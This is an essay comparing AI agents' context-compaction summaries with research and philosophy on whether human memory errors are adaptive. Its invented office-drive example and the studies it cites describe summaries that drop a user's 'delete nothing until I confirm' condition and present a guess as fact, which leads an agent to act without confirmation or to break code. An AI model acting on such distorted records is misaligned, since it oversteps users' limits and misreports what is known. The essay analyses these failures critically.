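# Does the argument that human memory errors are adaptive apply to the summaries AI agents write for themselves?

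## What is being compared when an agent's summary is likened to a human memory?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a language model repeatedly. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a command, and the program performs it and sends back the result along with everything that came before. The model keeps nothing between calls, so this history is its only record of the task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and the history of a long task outgrows it. Most agents then replace the history with a shorter version, a step developers call *compaction*. The shorter version leaves things out and sometimes includes things that never happened.

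Human memory has both faults too, and many psychologists regard its errors as side effects of useful processes. Some AI researchers have applied this idea to machines. Whether it holds there depends on what is being compared.

### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how compaction works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose basic design most popular agents share. In the paper's example, a user asks Codex to fix an error in a Python file. The model requests the file, finds the fault on line 42 and sends a correction. It then asks the program to run the tests, which print so much output that the history grows too long and is compacted in four steps.

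1. The program detects that the history has crossed a threshold somewhat below the full context window. Programs measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a documentation page for developers, gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens. UK AISI's *Compaction*, which documents the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute, gives 90% of the window.
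2. The program sends the history to a model, usually the one already at work on the task, with a fixed instruction to summarize it. Anthropic's default instruction warns that the raw history may no longer be accessible afterwards, and asks for anything helpful, including the state of the task, the next steps and what the model has learned.
3. The summary takes the place of the history. The program may keep the full transcript in storage, but later calls to the model no longer include it.
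4. The agent continues from the summary. New results accumulate behind it, and when the history reaches the threshold again, the next compaction works on the old summary plus whatever has happened since.

The *compactor* is the model or procedure that writes the shorter version, and it has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. In the Codex example, if it kept the decision about line 42 and dropped the test output, the agent would have a record of what it changed but not of which tests failed. Keeping only the test output would instead leave the agent without a record of the fix.

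A program could avoid making summaries of summaries by going back to the full transcript every time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, writing one fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Deployed agents therefore build each summary on the last one, and Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls the cumulative effect *summarization drift*. Rare details are the most likely to be lost. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call a company's production database directly, which might survive the first compaction but be missing by the third.

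Designs differ in the details. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first tries to shrink bulky tool outputs and asks for a summary only if that doesn't free enough room. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option that keeps the most recent turns word for word and summarizes only the older ones. OpenAI offers developers a form of compaction that returns an encrypted item instead of readable text. The comparison with human memory is easiest to examine for *summarizers*, the compactors that write prose, because anyone who has the transcript can compare the prose with it.

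### Memory as construction

The comparison draws on the view that human memory is *constructive*, meaning that a person who remembers an event rebuilds it from stored pieces and general knowledge instead of replaying a record. Schacter, in *Memory: sins and virtues* (2013), traces the idea back at least to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 described remembering as an imaginative reconstruction. Bartlett thought people rely on a schema, an organized body of past experience that captures what such events are usually like. A schema helps people make sense of the world, but it can also fill a gap in memory with something that did not happen.

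In the classic demonstration, participants study a list of words related to sleep: *tired, bed, awake, rest, dream, night, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, pillow, peace, yawn* and *drowsy*. The word *sleep* itself is not on the list. Later the experimenter shows them single words and asks whether each one was on the list. Some were, such as *dream*, and some are new and unrelated to sleep, such as *butter*. One is *sleep*, and participants frequently claim to have studied it. Psychologists call this the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, after the researchers who devised and revived it, and they call the missing word the *lure*. One common explanation is that people retain the gist of the list and judge the test words by it.

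How often people accept the unseen word depends on the list. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), which gave the task to language models, took its lists from an earlier study in which people accepted the unseen word 70% of the time. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists built to produce this error and found that some produced it much more often than others. The 70% therefore applies to particular lists and is not a general rate of false memory.

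Researchers who compare agents with people do not always mean the same kind of memory. Du likens the context window to working memory, the few items a person can hold in mind at once. *REMORY* (2026), which proposes a learned memory to accompany the written summary, makes the same comparison but notes that a person holds only a few chunks, while a current agent holds between 0.2 and 1.0 million tokens. A summary is closer to a person's memory of a past episode, since each stands in for an original that is no longer in view. The match is still loose, because a person who forgets a detail may later recover it from long-term memory, whereas an agent has only the summary unless its designers let it consult the transcript.

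### Omission and distortion in one summary

Loss in a summary can be an *omission*, which leaves out something true, or a *distortion*, which adds something the original does not support. Schacter makes a similar distinction among his seven "sins" of human memory. Three are kinds of forgetting, three are cases in which a memory is present but wrong, and the last is unwanted memories that persist.

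An invented case shows both losses side by side. Ruth, an office manager, sets an agent to work on her firm's shared drive, and the transcript records these events:

1. Ruth asks the agent to free 200 GB and adds a condition: delete nothing until I confirm.
2. The agent lists the folders. The largest are client-video (310 GB), old-backup (210 GB) and renders (90 GB), and sixty small ones follow.
3. The agent finds that old-backup has not changed for fourteen months. The model notes that the folder is probably a copy of files the firm also keeps in the cloud.
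4. The agent begins to compare the folder with the cloud. The connection drops after 40% of the files, all of which match.
5. The history crosses the threshold, and compaction begins.

The summarizer then writes:

> Goal: free 200 GB on the shared drive. Largest folders: client-video (310 GB), old-backup (210 GB), renders (90 GB). old-backup has not changed for fourteen months and is a complete copy of files in the cloud. Next step: free the space.

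The summary omits Ruth's condition, which was a *side constraint*, a standing instruction on how the agent may do the task. The words "is a complete copy" are a distortion, because the transcript supports only a guess and a partial check. The summary also omits the sixty small folders, but this probably does no harm, since compaction is meant to drop such detail. An agent that continues from this summary has a good reason to delete old-backup and no reason to wait for Ruth, and nothing in the text would alert it to the missing condition or the unsupported claim.

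Real agents fail through both omission and distortion. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was told to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code. Across the workloads tested, roughly 90% of the failures were omissions, and the rest were distortions or mixed cases. The tests used two fairly small open models, so the proportion may differ for stronger ones. Stronger models still have the problem, though. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports that compaction can distort the state of a task as well as omit parts of it, and that the best model it tested, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.5% accuracy after compaction, compared with an average of 56.7%.

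Both of Ruth's losses also have close counterparts in these studies. *Lost in Compaction* inserted side constraints into agents' histories, such as an instruction not to delete any emails before the user confirms, and found that current compactors kept 17% of them on average. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined summaries that contain the compactor's own plans and reasoning. Much of that material was not based on anything the environment had returned, and after compaction the agent could not tell it from established fact. The guess about old-backup came to be treated as fact in much the same way.

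### The argument from memory to summaries

The argument that would excuse such losses runs as follows:

1. Human memory errors come from processes that benefit us.
2. An agent's summary errs in similar ways.
3. So the summary's errors, too, are the acceptable price of something useful.

Parts of this argument have already been published. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, call forgetting "not a bug, but a feature" in both human cognition and artificial intelligence, and they appeal to the forgetting mechanisms that human memory has evolved. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) suggests that forgetting in language models may be a "functional adaptation mechanism". Neither work defends the whole argument as it applies to compaction. Gu and colleagues recommend a designed policy that removes greetings, outdated preferences and dangerous content from an agent's stored memory, whereas Ruth's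 condition was lost by accident. *Forgetting as a Feature* is about how a model weighs evidence while producing an answer. Both works also discuss only forgetting, so even if they are right, they don't justify distortion.

The argument can fail at the second premise if the errors are not really alike, but there is some evidence that they are. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrite a store of lessons from past tasks, a process they liken to how human memory consolidates experience. The rewriting dropped useful details and introduced spurious rules. Compaction is related but different, because it replaces the history of a task in progress, while the store carries lessons from one task to another.

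The word-list task suggests the opposite. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* found that larger models did not mistakenly accept the lure as people do. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) did find an effect and described it as highly consistent with the human one, but it was small: the model accepted 11.4% of lures, against 5.3% of other words that were not on the list. The first study, at least, is weaker evidence than it seems, because its lists were part of the same dialogue as the questions and the model could still read them. A fair comparison with human memory would compact the lists first and then question a model that had only the summary. The errors also differ in kind, since the best-known human demonstration is of a distortion, while most of the agent failures that Chen and colleagues counted were omissions.

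Even if the errors are alike, the argument applies to agents only if whatever produces their errors also brings a benefit to which the errors are tied. For people, the proposed benefit is that remembering the gist helps them generalize. An agent's summary depends on a token limit, a developer's prompt and the model's training, which in some systems includes rewards for good summaries. Any of these could produce a human-looking error for reasons unrelated to a benefit. The false claim about old-backup could come from a general skill at picking out what matters, which helps elsewhere in the task, or from a prompt that never asked the model to mark its guesses. In the second case, the agent could have avoided the error by adding "probably", without losing any benefit.

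Developers have to decide whether such a loss is a bug or a tradeoff, whether or not they have thought about psychology. The makers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, acknowledged in January 2026 that an agent's knowledge can degrade after summarization because the compression is lossy. *Cursor's compression isn't a bug. It's how it works*, a post by the blogger Arthur, drew attention to the remark. Anthropic advises developers to write their own summarization prompt when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs, which treats at least some losses as faults to repair. If Ruth's missing condition is a bug, somebody should write a test that fails whenever a side constraint disappears, and change the compactor until it passes. If it is a tradeoff, developers should warn users and leave the compactor alone. A developer who mistakes a bug for a tradeoff puts Ruth's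 files at risk unnecessarily, while one who mistakes a tradeoff for a bug will keep adding detail until the summary is nearly as long as the history it was meant to replace.

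## What is the case that human memory errors are adaptive?

The argument that would excuse an AI agent's faulty summary starts from the claim that human memory errors come from processes that benefit people. In *Memory distortion*, Schacter, Guerin and St Jacques (2011) defend this claim for three kinds of error. The more common view had been that such errors reveal a defect. Schacter and colleagues quote the psychologists Anderson and Milson, who wrote in 1989 that artificial intelligence researchers always objected to using human memory as a model because they would not want anything so unreliable.

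The arguments that human memory errors are adaptive all have the same form. A useful mental process sometimes produces false memories, so a false memory doesn't show that the process is broken. The benefit comes from the process, not from the error itself. Suppose a witness sees a blue car leave an accident and later hears someone else call it green. If she then remembers a green car, that error doesn't help her, but updating her memory with what she learns after an event usually does.

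This distinction is easy to lose in retelling. *Defending the narrative self* (2026) attributes to Schacter the conclusion that the "seven sins" of memory themselves "serve an adaptive purpose". *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* (2018), a philosophical paper, more carefully looks for the benefit in having the mechanisms that produce the false beliefs. The difference matters in practice because preventing a false memory would lose a benefit if the memory itself did good. If false memories are only side effects, preventing them is purely a gain as long as the useful process keeps working.

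All three kinds of error in the 2011 review are distortions, so it offers no direct support for excusing omissions.

### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened and can even give them a memory of it, an effect psychologists call *imagination inflation*. *Imagination can create false autobiographical memories* (Mazzoni and Memon, 2003) tested this on British students, 72 of whom completed the experiment. The students first rated how likely it was that they had experienced various events before the age of six. A week later, one group imagined a nurse taking a skin sample from their little finger and read a short passage about a dentist extracting a milk tooth. The other group imagined the tooth extraction and read about the skin sample. After another week, everyone described any memories they had of either event.

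The researchers had searched for records of the skin procedure and found none of it ever being performed in the United Kingdom. Even so, about 30% of the students who had imagined it reported remembering it, nearly four times the rate among those who had only read about it. Familiarity with the idea can't explain the difference, since both groups had come across it.

Some of these memories may have been faint, because the scoring counted a remark like "I vaguely remember something" as a weak memory. Reported rates of false memory depend heavily on such scoring decisions. *The seven sins of memory* (Schacter, 2021) describes a study in which 70% of students seemed to acquire a false memory of having committed a crime as adolescents. When other researchers rescored the reports to separate students who seemed to remember the crime from those who merely believed it had happened, the figure fell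 to between 25% and 30%.

The useful process in this case is imagining what might happen. Schacter and colleagues argue that people confuse memory with imagination partly because both rely on much the same parts of the brain. In one brain-imaging study that they describe, people read the names of objects and pictured each one, but saw photographs of only half of them. Regions that support visual imagery had been more active when people pictured the objects whose photographs they later wrongly claimed to have seen.

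### Remembering the gist

People who claim to have seen *sleep* on a list of related words that didn't include it are making a gist-based or associative error. Psychologists disagree about whether relying on the overall meaning of the list and relying on links between individual words are one mechanism or two. The error is easy to produce. In *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*, Devitt and Foster (2025) gave people eight word lists in an online task. The 151 younger adults accepted 67% of the lures (related words that weren't on the lists), compared with 82% of the words they had studied and 19% of words from other lists.

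Schacter and colleagues argue that associations organize what people learn, which makes it easier to remember. They also argue that keeping the gist of an experience helps people generalize from it.

Several findings connect the error to these processes. People with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobes, which are essential for forming memories, make fewer such errors than healthy people. During study, an area of the left prefrontal cortex that handles meaning is more active for items that people later recognize correctly, and its activity also predicts false recognition of related items. *On the evolution of a functional approach to memory* (Schacter, 2021) describes a study of the temporal pole, a region that represents what concepts mean. The more closely a lure's pattern of activity there resembled the patterns of the words on its list, the more often that list had produced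 false memories in earlier tests on other people (a correlation of 0.40). These findings suggest that the error comes from normal processing of meaning, but none of them measures how beneficial that processing is.

One experiment seems to go further and show that a false memory can itself be useful. Children and adults studied word lists and then solved puzzles that asked for a single word to go with three others, such as *sleep* for *walk*, *beauty* and *over*. Studying a list of words related to *sleep*, but not *sleep* itself, improved performance only when people had falsely recalled *sleep*, and the experimenters concluded that false memories can sometimes be beneficial. An equally good explanation is that the list brought *sleep* to mind more strongly in some people than in others, which both misled them in the memory test and gave them the answer to the puzzle. If so, someone who thought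 of *sleep* but correctly remembered that it was not on the list should have solved the puzzle just as easily.

Schacter and colleagues also suggest that remembering the gist saves storage, since people can keep a compact record and infer the rest. An experiment complicates this. After studying pictures, 30 people had to pick a studied picture from a set of three or reject the whole set. They often chose a picture that merely resembled a studied one when the studied one was absent, but overwhelmingly chose correctly when both were present. They had stored the details that distinguished the two pictures and failed to retrieve them, so at least in this experiment, they made the error without saving any storage.

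### Taking in later information

Devitt and Foster also tested *post-event misinformation*, in which something people learn after an event changes their memory of it. They showed 166 younger and 188 older adults a silent video of an electrician stealing from a client's home. Participants then read an account of the video that got four details wrong, such as having the electrician drink Pepsi when the video had shown Coke. The account described four other details vaguely, such as calling his drink a soda. In a test with two options per question, younger adults chose the wrong option for 58% of the misreported details and 32% of the vague ones. The figures for older adults were 61% and 29%.

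According to Schacter and colleagues, the useful process is updating, which lets memory absorb relevant new information. Devitt and Foster did not set out to measure this benefit, but their figures give some indication of it. For twelve further questions, the account had correctly repeated what the video showed, and younger adults answered 90% of these correctly, compared with 68% for the vague details. Relying on the account seems to have helped when the account was right and led to errors when it was wrong, although the twelve questions may simply have been easier.

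Other experiments suggest that recalling a memory opens it to change. In one series, people learned a set of objects and then, 48 hours later, a second set. Some were reminded of the first set just before learning the second. After another 48 hours, when asked to recall the first set, the reminded group included more objects from the second set than the others did. The reminder did not make people include objects from the first set when they recalled the second, though it should have if they had merely lost track of which set each object came from.

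A brain-imaging study by Edelson and colleagues separated real changes in memory from mere conformity. Participants watched a film in a group and later answered questions about it alone. Four days after that test, they answered again, this time seeing answers that supposedly came from the other viewers. They made more errors when the answers they saw were false. After learning that these answers had been random, participants corrected some of their errors but kept others. Only the lasting errors had come with extra activity in the medial temporal lobes when participants saw the false answers, as one would expect if the brain had stored those answers like other new information.

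Schacter and colleagues acknowledge that the same openness to new information is a problem for an eyewitness, who needs to know where each detail came from.

### What "adaptive" commits Schacter to

In evolutionary theory, an *adaptation* is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured it for a particular effect. People also use *adaptive* more loosely, for any trait that benefits its bearer now, whatever its origin. Schacter's *Adaptive constructive processes and the future of memory* (2012) explicitly uses the looser sense, "a beneficial characteristic of an organism", and makes no claim about the evolutionary origins of the processes it describes.

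Schacter had taken nearly the same position a year earlier, in the 2011 review. He and his colleagues wrote that the available data could not settle which sense of "adaptive" applied to these errors, and that their perspective did not require the errors to be adaptations in the strict sense. They also cited McKay and Dennett, who had analyzed mistaken beliefs and concluded that only one kind, an unrealistically positive view of oneself, met the criteria for an adaptation.

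Schacter made a bolder argument in his 2001 book on the seven sins of memory. As he recounts in his 2021 paper on the functional approach, he asked in the book why evolution would produce such a flawed and potentially dangerous system, and offered an answer for each sin. He classed two of them, forgetting over time and the persistence of unwanted memories, as adaptations. He classed the others as either *exaptations*, traits that selection favoured for one function and that later came to serve another, or *spandrels*, which begin as unintended by-products of some other feature. He repeats this classification in the 2021 paper and warns that it is often hard to tell which account is right. He then sets the distinctions aside and turns to experiments.

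The central claim has therefore changed little, but it now rests more on experiments. In his update on the seven sins, Schacter admits that there was little experimental evidence for the adaptive view in 2001, when he relied on functional and evolutionary analyses. He considers the evidence gathered since then increasingly impressive. However, none of the experiments shows what natural selection favoured in our ancestors, so the case can draw only little support from evolution.

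### Recombining the past to imagine the future

Much of the newer evidence concerns the *constructive episodic simulation hypothesis*, which Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed in 2007. Episodic memory is memory for particular past events. The future rarely repeats one of those events exactly, so a person preparing for it has to combine pieces of several, such as a colleague, a restaurant and an awkward conversation, into a scene that has never happened. This is possible only if the pieces of a memory can be separated from one another. The drawback is that someone trying to remember may combine pieces from different events by mistake, or take an imagined scene for a real one.

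The first evidence was that remembering and imagining resemble each other. Both engage the same network of brain regions, and amnesic patients often have trouble with both. Older adults also describe both past and future events in less detail than younger adults do. These similarities make it likely that the two abilities share mechanisms, but they do not show that recombination causes errors. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's interview *Putting Together the Puzzle of Adaptive Constructive Memory* (2019), Schacter said that he and Addis had no direct evidence for that link at first.

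Carpenter and Schacter later looked for the link within the same people. They showed participants pairs of scenes that had one object in common. In one pair, a man and a boy appeared separately with the same toy, but the man's room had a white couch and the boy's had a brown one. The next day, participants had to work out who was connected to whom and recall details of each scene. They were more likely to misremember the man's couch as brown after correctly connecting the man with the boy than after getting the connection wrong.

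The result is persuasive because it depended on the order of the tests. When the question about the couch came before the question about the connection, correct and incorrect inferences did not differ in this way. If some pairs of scenes had been easier both to connect and to confuse, the order should not have mattered. Joining the two scenes appears to have mixed up their details. The pattern held in four experiments, and a later brain-imaging study found that when people made the mistake, activity in the front of the hippocampus resembled the activity that the wrong detail had evoked earlier.

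*Adaptive false memory* (Dewhurst, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) came closer to testing the effect of imagining the future, which is different from inferring a connection. People rated the words on six lists for relevance to a future event, relevance to a past event, or pleasantness. In a surprise test, those who had thought about the future recalled more lures, while correct recall was the same in every group. The future task also increased false recognition, but not when the experimenters presented the words in random order, so this second effect seems to depend on words with a common theme appearing together.

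Schacter's laboratory tested the effect of a short training exercise in recalling the details of a video. The exercise helps people imagine future events in richer detail and solve practical problems. When participants did it just before a word-list test, they falsely recalled more lures but did not recall more of the real words. This is more direct evidence for the hypothesis than a similarity between brain scans, because an exercise that helps with one task caused errors in another.

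An experiment on mice tested a related mechanism at the level of single neurons. Cells that store one event remain easy to excite for about six hours, so another event soon afterwards tends to be stored in some of the same cells, which may help animals link related experiences. Mice that had learned to fear a tone also froze at a different, harmless tone if they had heard it three hours after the training, but not if they had heard it 24 hours after. Silencing the relevant cells at three hours reduced this false fear, and activating them at 24 hours increased it. The experiment shows what causes the error, but it did not measure any benefit from the linking.

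The hypothesis also assumes that imagining the future is useful, and Schacter devotes much of his 2012 paper to reasons to doubt this. People mispredict how happy events will make them and underestimate how long tasks will take. In 1976, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election became more likely to predict that he would. Schacter replies that some of these failures may begin in memory. Someone who remembers last year's tax return as an hour's work, when it took all afternoon, will set aside too little time this year. This explains why the forecast is wrong, but it doesn't show that imagining the future is useful.

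Better support comes from studies in which imagining the future changes what people do. People, including those with alcohol dependence or at high risk of type 2 diabetes, become more willing to wait for a larger, later reward when they imagine enjoying it. Imagining an action can also make people more likely to remember to do it. But no experiment described here compares these benefits with the memory errors on a common scale.

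### Who makes more errors?

If false memories are a by-product of a useful ability, we might expect people with more of that ability to make more errors. But in his 2012 paper, Schacter cites studies in which people made more memory errors if they had lower intelligence, more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, or a tendency to dissociation, meaning disruptions in consciousness. He grants that this may seem to cast doubt on the adaptive view. He responds with evidence that some distortions do come from useful processes, but this doesn't explain the correlations.

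A fuller reply draws on one standard account, in which a false memory has two causes: something brings the wrong item to mind, and the person then fails to notice that it came from thought and not from the event. People who are poor at this check will make more errors even if the process that brings items to mind is equally useful to everybody. The reply preserves the claim that this process is useful, but it weakens the excuse for the errors, because it means that some of them come from weak checking, which benefits nobody.

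People who are prone to one kind of false memory may also not be prone to others. Devitt and Foster tested the same participants with misinformation, word lists and compound words. In the compound-word test, someone who has studied *snowman* and *sandcastle* may wrongly remember *sandman*. After correcting for a general tendency to answer "old", they found no overall correlation between any two kinds of error, in younger or older adults. The finding about intelligence came from misinformation and the one about post-traumatic stress from word lists, so neither necessarily extends to the other errors. Devitt and Foster also found no relationship between working memory and any of the three errors, and Mazzoni and Memon found none between dissociation and the effects of imagination.

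A more direct test measures the supposedly useful ability and the error in the same people. Hunt and Chittka (2014), in *False memory susceptibility is correlated with categorisation ability in humans*, did this with 39 students. The students studied 18 word lists and recalled 41% of the lures on average. They also looked at sets of five words and tried to pick the two that did not belong with the other three. Those who made fewer mistakes on this task tended to recall more lures, with a correlation of −0.345 between the two error counts. The correlation was weaker for recognition and not statistically significant. Another study that Schacter cites found that people who were good at finding a common associate for several words were also more prone to word-list errors.

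The largest of these tests went against the adaptive view. In the preprint *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied 202 young adults, who recalled 43% of the lures. Four tasks measured how well each person generalized, for instance by sorting new faces into families after learning some members of each. Four others measured memory for detail, such as the exact colour of an object. The researchers expected good generalizers to make more errors, but they made slightly fewer (a correlation of −0.15). Once the analysis took memory for detail into account, generalization did not predict false recall, while better memory for detail still predicted fewer errors. Good generalizers also recalled more of the words that had been on the lists.

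Both studies could be right if there is a trade-off for word associations but none for generalization in the broad sense. Hunt and Chittka's questions were about which words go together, which is close to the skill that brings a lure to mind, whereas Warner and colleagues used faces, cartoon animals and photographs of objects. For the broad claim, which Schacter makes about gist, the larger study should carry more weight, at least until someone repeats it with more than five word lists.

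It also doesn't refute the experiment with the couches. Warner and colleagues point out that participants made those errors only after being asked to make the connection, and only where they succeeded. Combining two memories may blur them at that moment, even if people who are good at combining memories don't make more errors in general.

### How many errors is the benefit worth?

Even a firm link between a useful process and an error would not show that people make the right number of errors. In 2012 Schacter described the ability to recombine memories as "sufficiently beneficial to the organism that it is worth the concomitant cost". On this view, people are better off with the ability and its errors than with neither. That could be true even if people could avoid half of the errors without losing any of the benefit.

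People seem able to avoid some memory errors. Warner and colleagues cite work in which people made fewer recognition errors after being told to attend to what was distinctive about each item. Devitt and Foster note that older adults can reduce their false memories when experimenters support them at retrieval, but often don't use the same strategies unprompted. In the picture experiment, too, people made errors while they still had the information that would have prevented them.

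The 2011 review does not provide enough to show that the error rate is optimal. *Optimal forgetting* (2020), which models memory as a form of compression, requires two more things: a limit on how much memory can hold and a *distortion function*, a rule that scores how bad each kind of error is. Together they determine which details to keep, and the answer changes with the scores. The shape of a stranger's glasses hardly matters to someone recalling a party, but it may matter a great deal to a witness, so a memory that was optimal for the first purpose could be poor for the second.

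*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026) adds a computer model in which a network learns to reconstruct episodes from compressed traces and, in the process, acquires general knowledge that helps it solve problems. The model makes it more plausible that compression and generalization go together, but a simulation cannot establish how many memory errors people must accept to be able to generalize.

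How much memory errors harm people is also uncertain. *Why might animals remember?* (2024) warns that researchers may overstate how often memory goes wrong, since a procedure that reliably induces errors in a laboratory is weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary circumstances. This helps the adaptive view, because benefits outweigh rare errors more easily than frequent ones. Some philosophers, including De Brigard, go further and deny that accuracy about the past is one of episodic memory's functions. But if laboratory rates are misleading, figures such as 58% and 67% don't show how much harm the useful processes do in daily life.

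A process that does more good than harm on average can still be disastrous on a particular day. In both of his 2021 papers, Schacter discusses parents who drive to work with an infant in the back seat, forget that the child is there, and leave the child to die in the heat. Typically something has changed their routine, they are driving on habit while thinking about other things, and nothing in view reminds them of the child. Driving on habit is useful on nearly every other morning, but that is no reason to leave out the warning devices that engineers have since developed to supply the missing reminder.

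## Does the case depend on natural selection, or could a designed thing meet the same standard?

Schacter argues that the processes behind memory errors benefit people, but he makes no claim about how those processes evolved. If the case for human memory doesn't depend on evolution, a compactor might meet the same standard even though it didn't evolve by natural selection. But "functional" can mean at least three things: that a process currently helps the person or system that has it, that it plays a part in something larger, or that it exists because of what it does. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

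### The heart's pumping and its noise

The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Almost everyone agrees that pumping is its function and the noise is not, so philosophers use this example to test theories of what a function is.

On one theory, a trait's functions are the benefits it provides. The heart's pumping keeps a person alive and its noise ordinarily does nothing for them, so only pumping counts as a function. But the noise does benefit a patient whose life is saved because a doctor hears a murmur, so the theory needs some way to exclude lucky benefits. Schwartz, in *Simulationism and the Function(s) of Episodic Memory*, raises a further problem for versions of the theory based on future survival. A trait improves an animal's chances only compared with some alternative, and it is often unclear which alternatives to consider. A heart is clearly better than no heart, but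 it isn't necessarily better than a slightly different one.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, instead defines a part's function by what it contributes to the abilities of the whole. Philosophers now call this *causal-role function*. We explain how an assembly line can produce a car by breaking the job into tasks and saying which worker does each, and Cummins explains bodies and minds in the same way. Suppose an analysis explains how a system can do something, such as carry oxygen around the body. Relative to that analysis, a part's function is to do f if the part can do f in that system and the analysis explains the system's ability partly by citing this capacity.

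On this definition, it doesn't matter how the part got there. Cummins imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic, where local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. The stone's function is to cast a shadow, though nobody put it there for that purpose.

The heart's noise is a harder case for Cummins. The heartbeat explains how the circulatory system can produce a throbbing sound at various speeds, so his account seems to give the heart the function of making noise. Cummins answers that an analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts do simpler and different things from the whole and are organized in a complex way. Analyzing a large noise into smaller noises is therefore of little interest. This makes the difference between a function and a mere effect a matter of degree, and where the line falls can change. If someone showed that the regular thumping helped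 to explain a psychological ability, Cummins would not object to calling the heart a noise-maker.

Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others developed a theory that defines a trait's function by its history. A *selected-effects function* is the effect for which a selection process retained or reproduced a trait. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and leave descendants with hearts. Those hearts also made noise, but the noise does not help explain why animals have hearts. It is a *by-product*, an effect that accompanies a useful trait but that neither selection nor a designer favoured.

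The theories also differ over malfunction. On the selected-effects theory, a heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping, because its history hasn't changed, so its failure to pump is a malfunction. On Cummins's definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so the stopped heart no longer has the function of pumping, and its failure to pump isn't a malfunction. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* replies that the usual argument for excluding dysfunction from theories like Cummins's is deeply flawed, and that calling a part dysfunctional can help explain how a system works. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists need a notion of normal, proper function even when they are only explaining how a body works.

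Anyone who wants to excuse a memory error has to show that it resembles the heart's noise more than it resembles cardiac arrest.

### Is memory for remembering?

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard argued in his 2014 article *Is Memory for Remembering?* against treating every false memory as a malfunction, which is how false memories look if memory is for remembering the past accurately. His reason was that false and distorted memories are common and follow regular patterns. If they were malfunctions, Schwartz quotes him as asking, "why would we have a system that malfunctions so constantly and so systematically?"

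De Brigard argues that remembering is one operation of a larger system for *episodic hypothetical thinking*, which means imagining particular events that might happen or might have happened. As in Schacter's account, recombining parts of past experiences sometimes produces a false memory, but De Brigard concludes that the system has still worked normally in many, though not all, cases of ordinary error. He goes further than Schacter, who can allow that memory is also for remembering.

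Schwartz first objects that De Brigard sets too high a standard for remembering. Suppose Jones wants to know whether he locked the front door this morning. He recalls turning the deadbolt, but he actually locked the doorknob. He still remembers well enough for his purpose. If he wanted to know which lock he had used, the same recollection would be a mistake. Whether memory fails people depends on what they need to know, so experiments that count inaccurate details don't show how often it fails them.

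The more serious objection is that De Brigard shifts between senses of "function". He says he is describing memory's role in a larger mechanism, which is a version of Cummins's idea. But the question of why we would have a system that malfunctions so much is about where the system came from, and its causal role doesn't answer that. Schwartz borrows an example from the biologist Richard Lewontin to show that what a trait does can differ from what it was selected for. Female green turtles dig their nests with their hind flippers, but it doesn't follow that selection shaped flippers for digging, or that they aren't for swimming. In the same way, memory could contribute to imagining the future and still be for remembering the past.

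Schwartz finds a similar shift in Schacter's work. In 2007 Schacter and Addis framed their hypothesis as being about the origins of constructive memory, but in 2012 Schacter said he was taking no position on origins. The 2007 version requires evidence about the past, while the 2012 version requires evidence that the process is beneficial today.

Schwartz also suggests that a system could malfunction constantly. Natural selection works with whatever material is available, so a panda strips bamboo with a clumsy "thumb" that is an enlarged wrist bone. A trait may also persist because it is good enough, especially if something else makes up for its failures, as writing does for human memory. These replies leave De Brigard's conclusion possible but unproven.

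Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin had made a broader complaint in 1979 about biologists who see that a trait is useful and infer that selection favoured it for that use. Their best-known example comes from St Mark's in Venice. Resting a dome on arches leaves tapering spaces between the arches, called spandrels, whether or not anyone decorates them. The mosaics in St Mark's fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold them. Schwartz applies the warning to memory, arguing that anyone who calls episodic memory an adaptation has to make the case for it, starting with evidence that it is a heritable trait on which selection could act.

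This objection does not apply to claims about present usefulness. Millikan (2021) counts biologically useful spandrels as having functions in Cummins's sense, although they lack proper functions, which come from a history of selection. Schacter claimed only usefulness in 2012, so the objection does not affect his position.

### How artifacts get their functions

A zipper has a function and can fail at it, even though natural selection didn't make it. The obvious explanation is that its designer intended it to do something. This explanation also covers new inventions. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga points out that Gideon Sundback's first zipper was already for joining two edges of cloth, and that an early prototype would have been for the same thing even if it didn't work.

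The main difficulty is that artifacts also have functions nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen a group's identity without anyone in the group intending it to. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, adds that it would take something like magic for a maker's goals to pass into an inanimate object. That seems too strong, because a customer's order can set a standard for a cake without becoming part of the cake.

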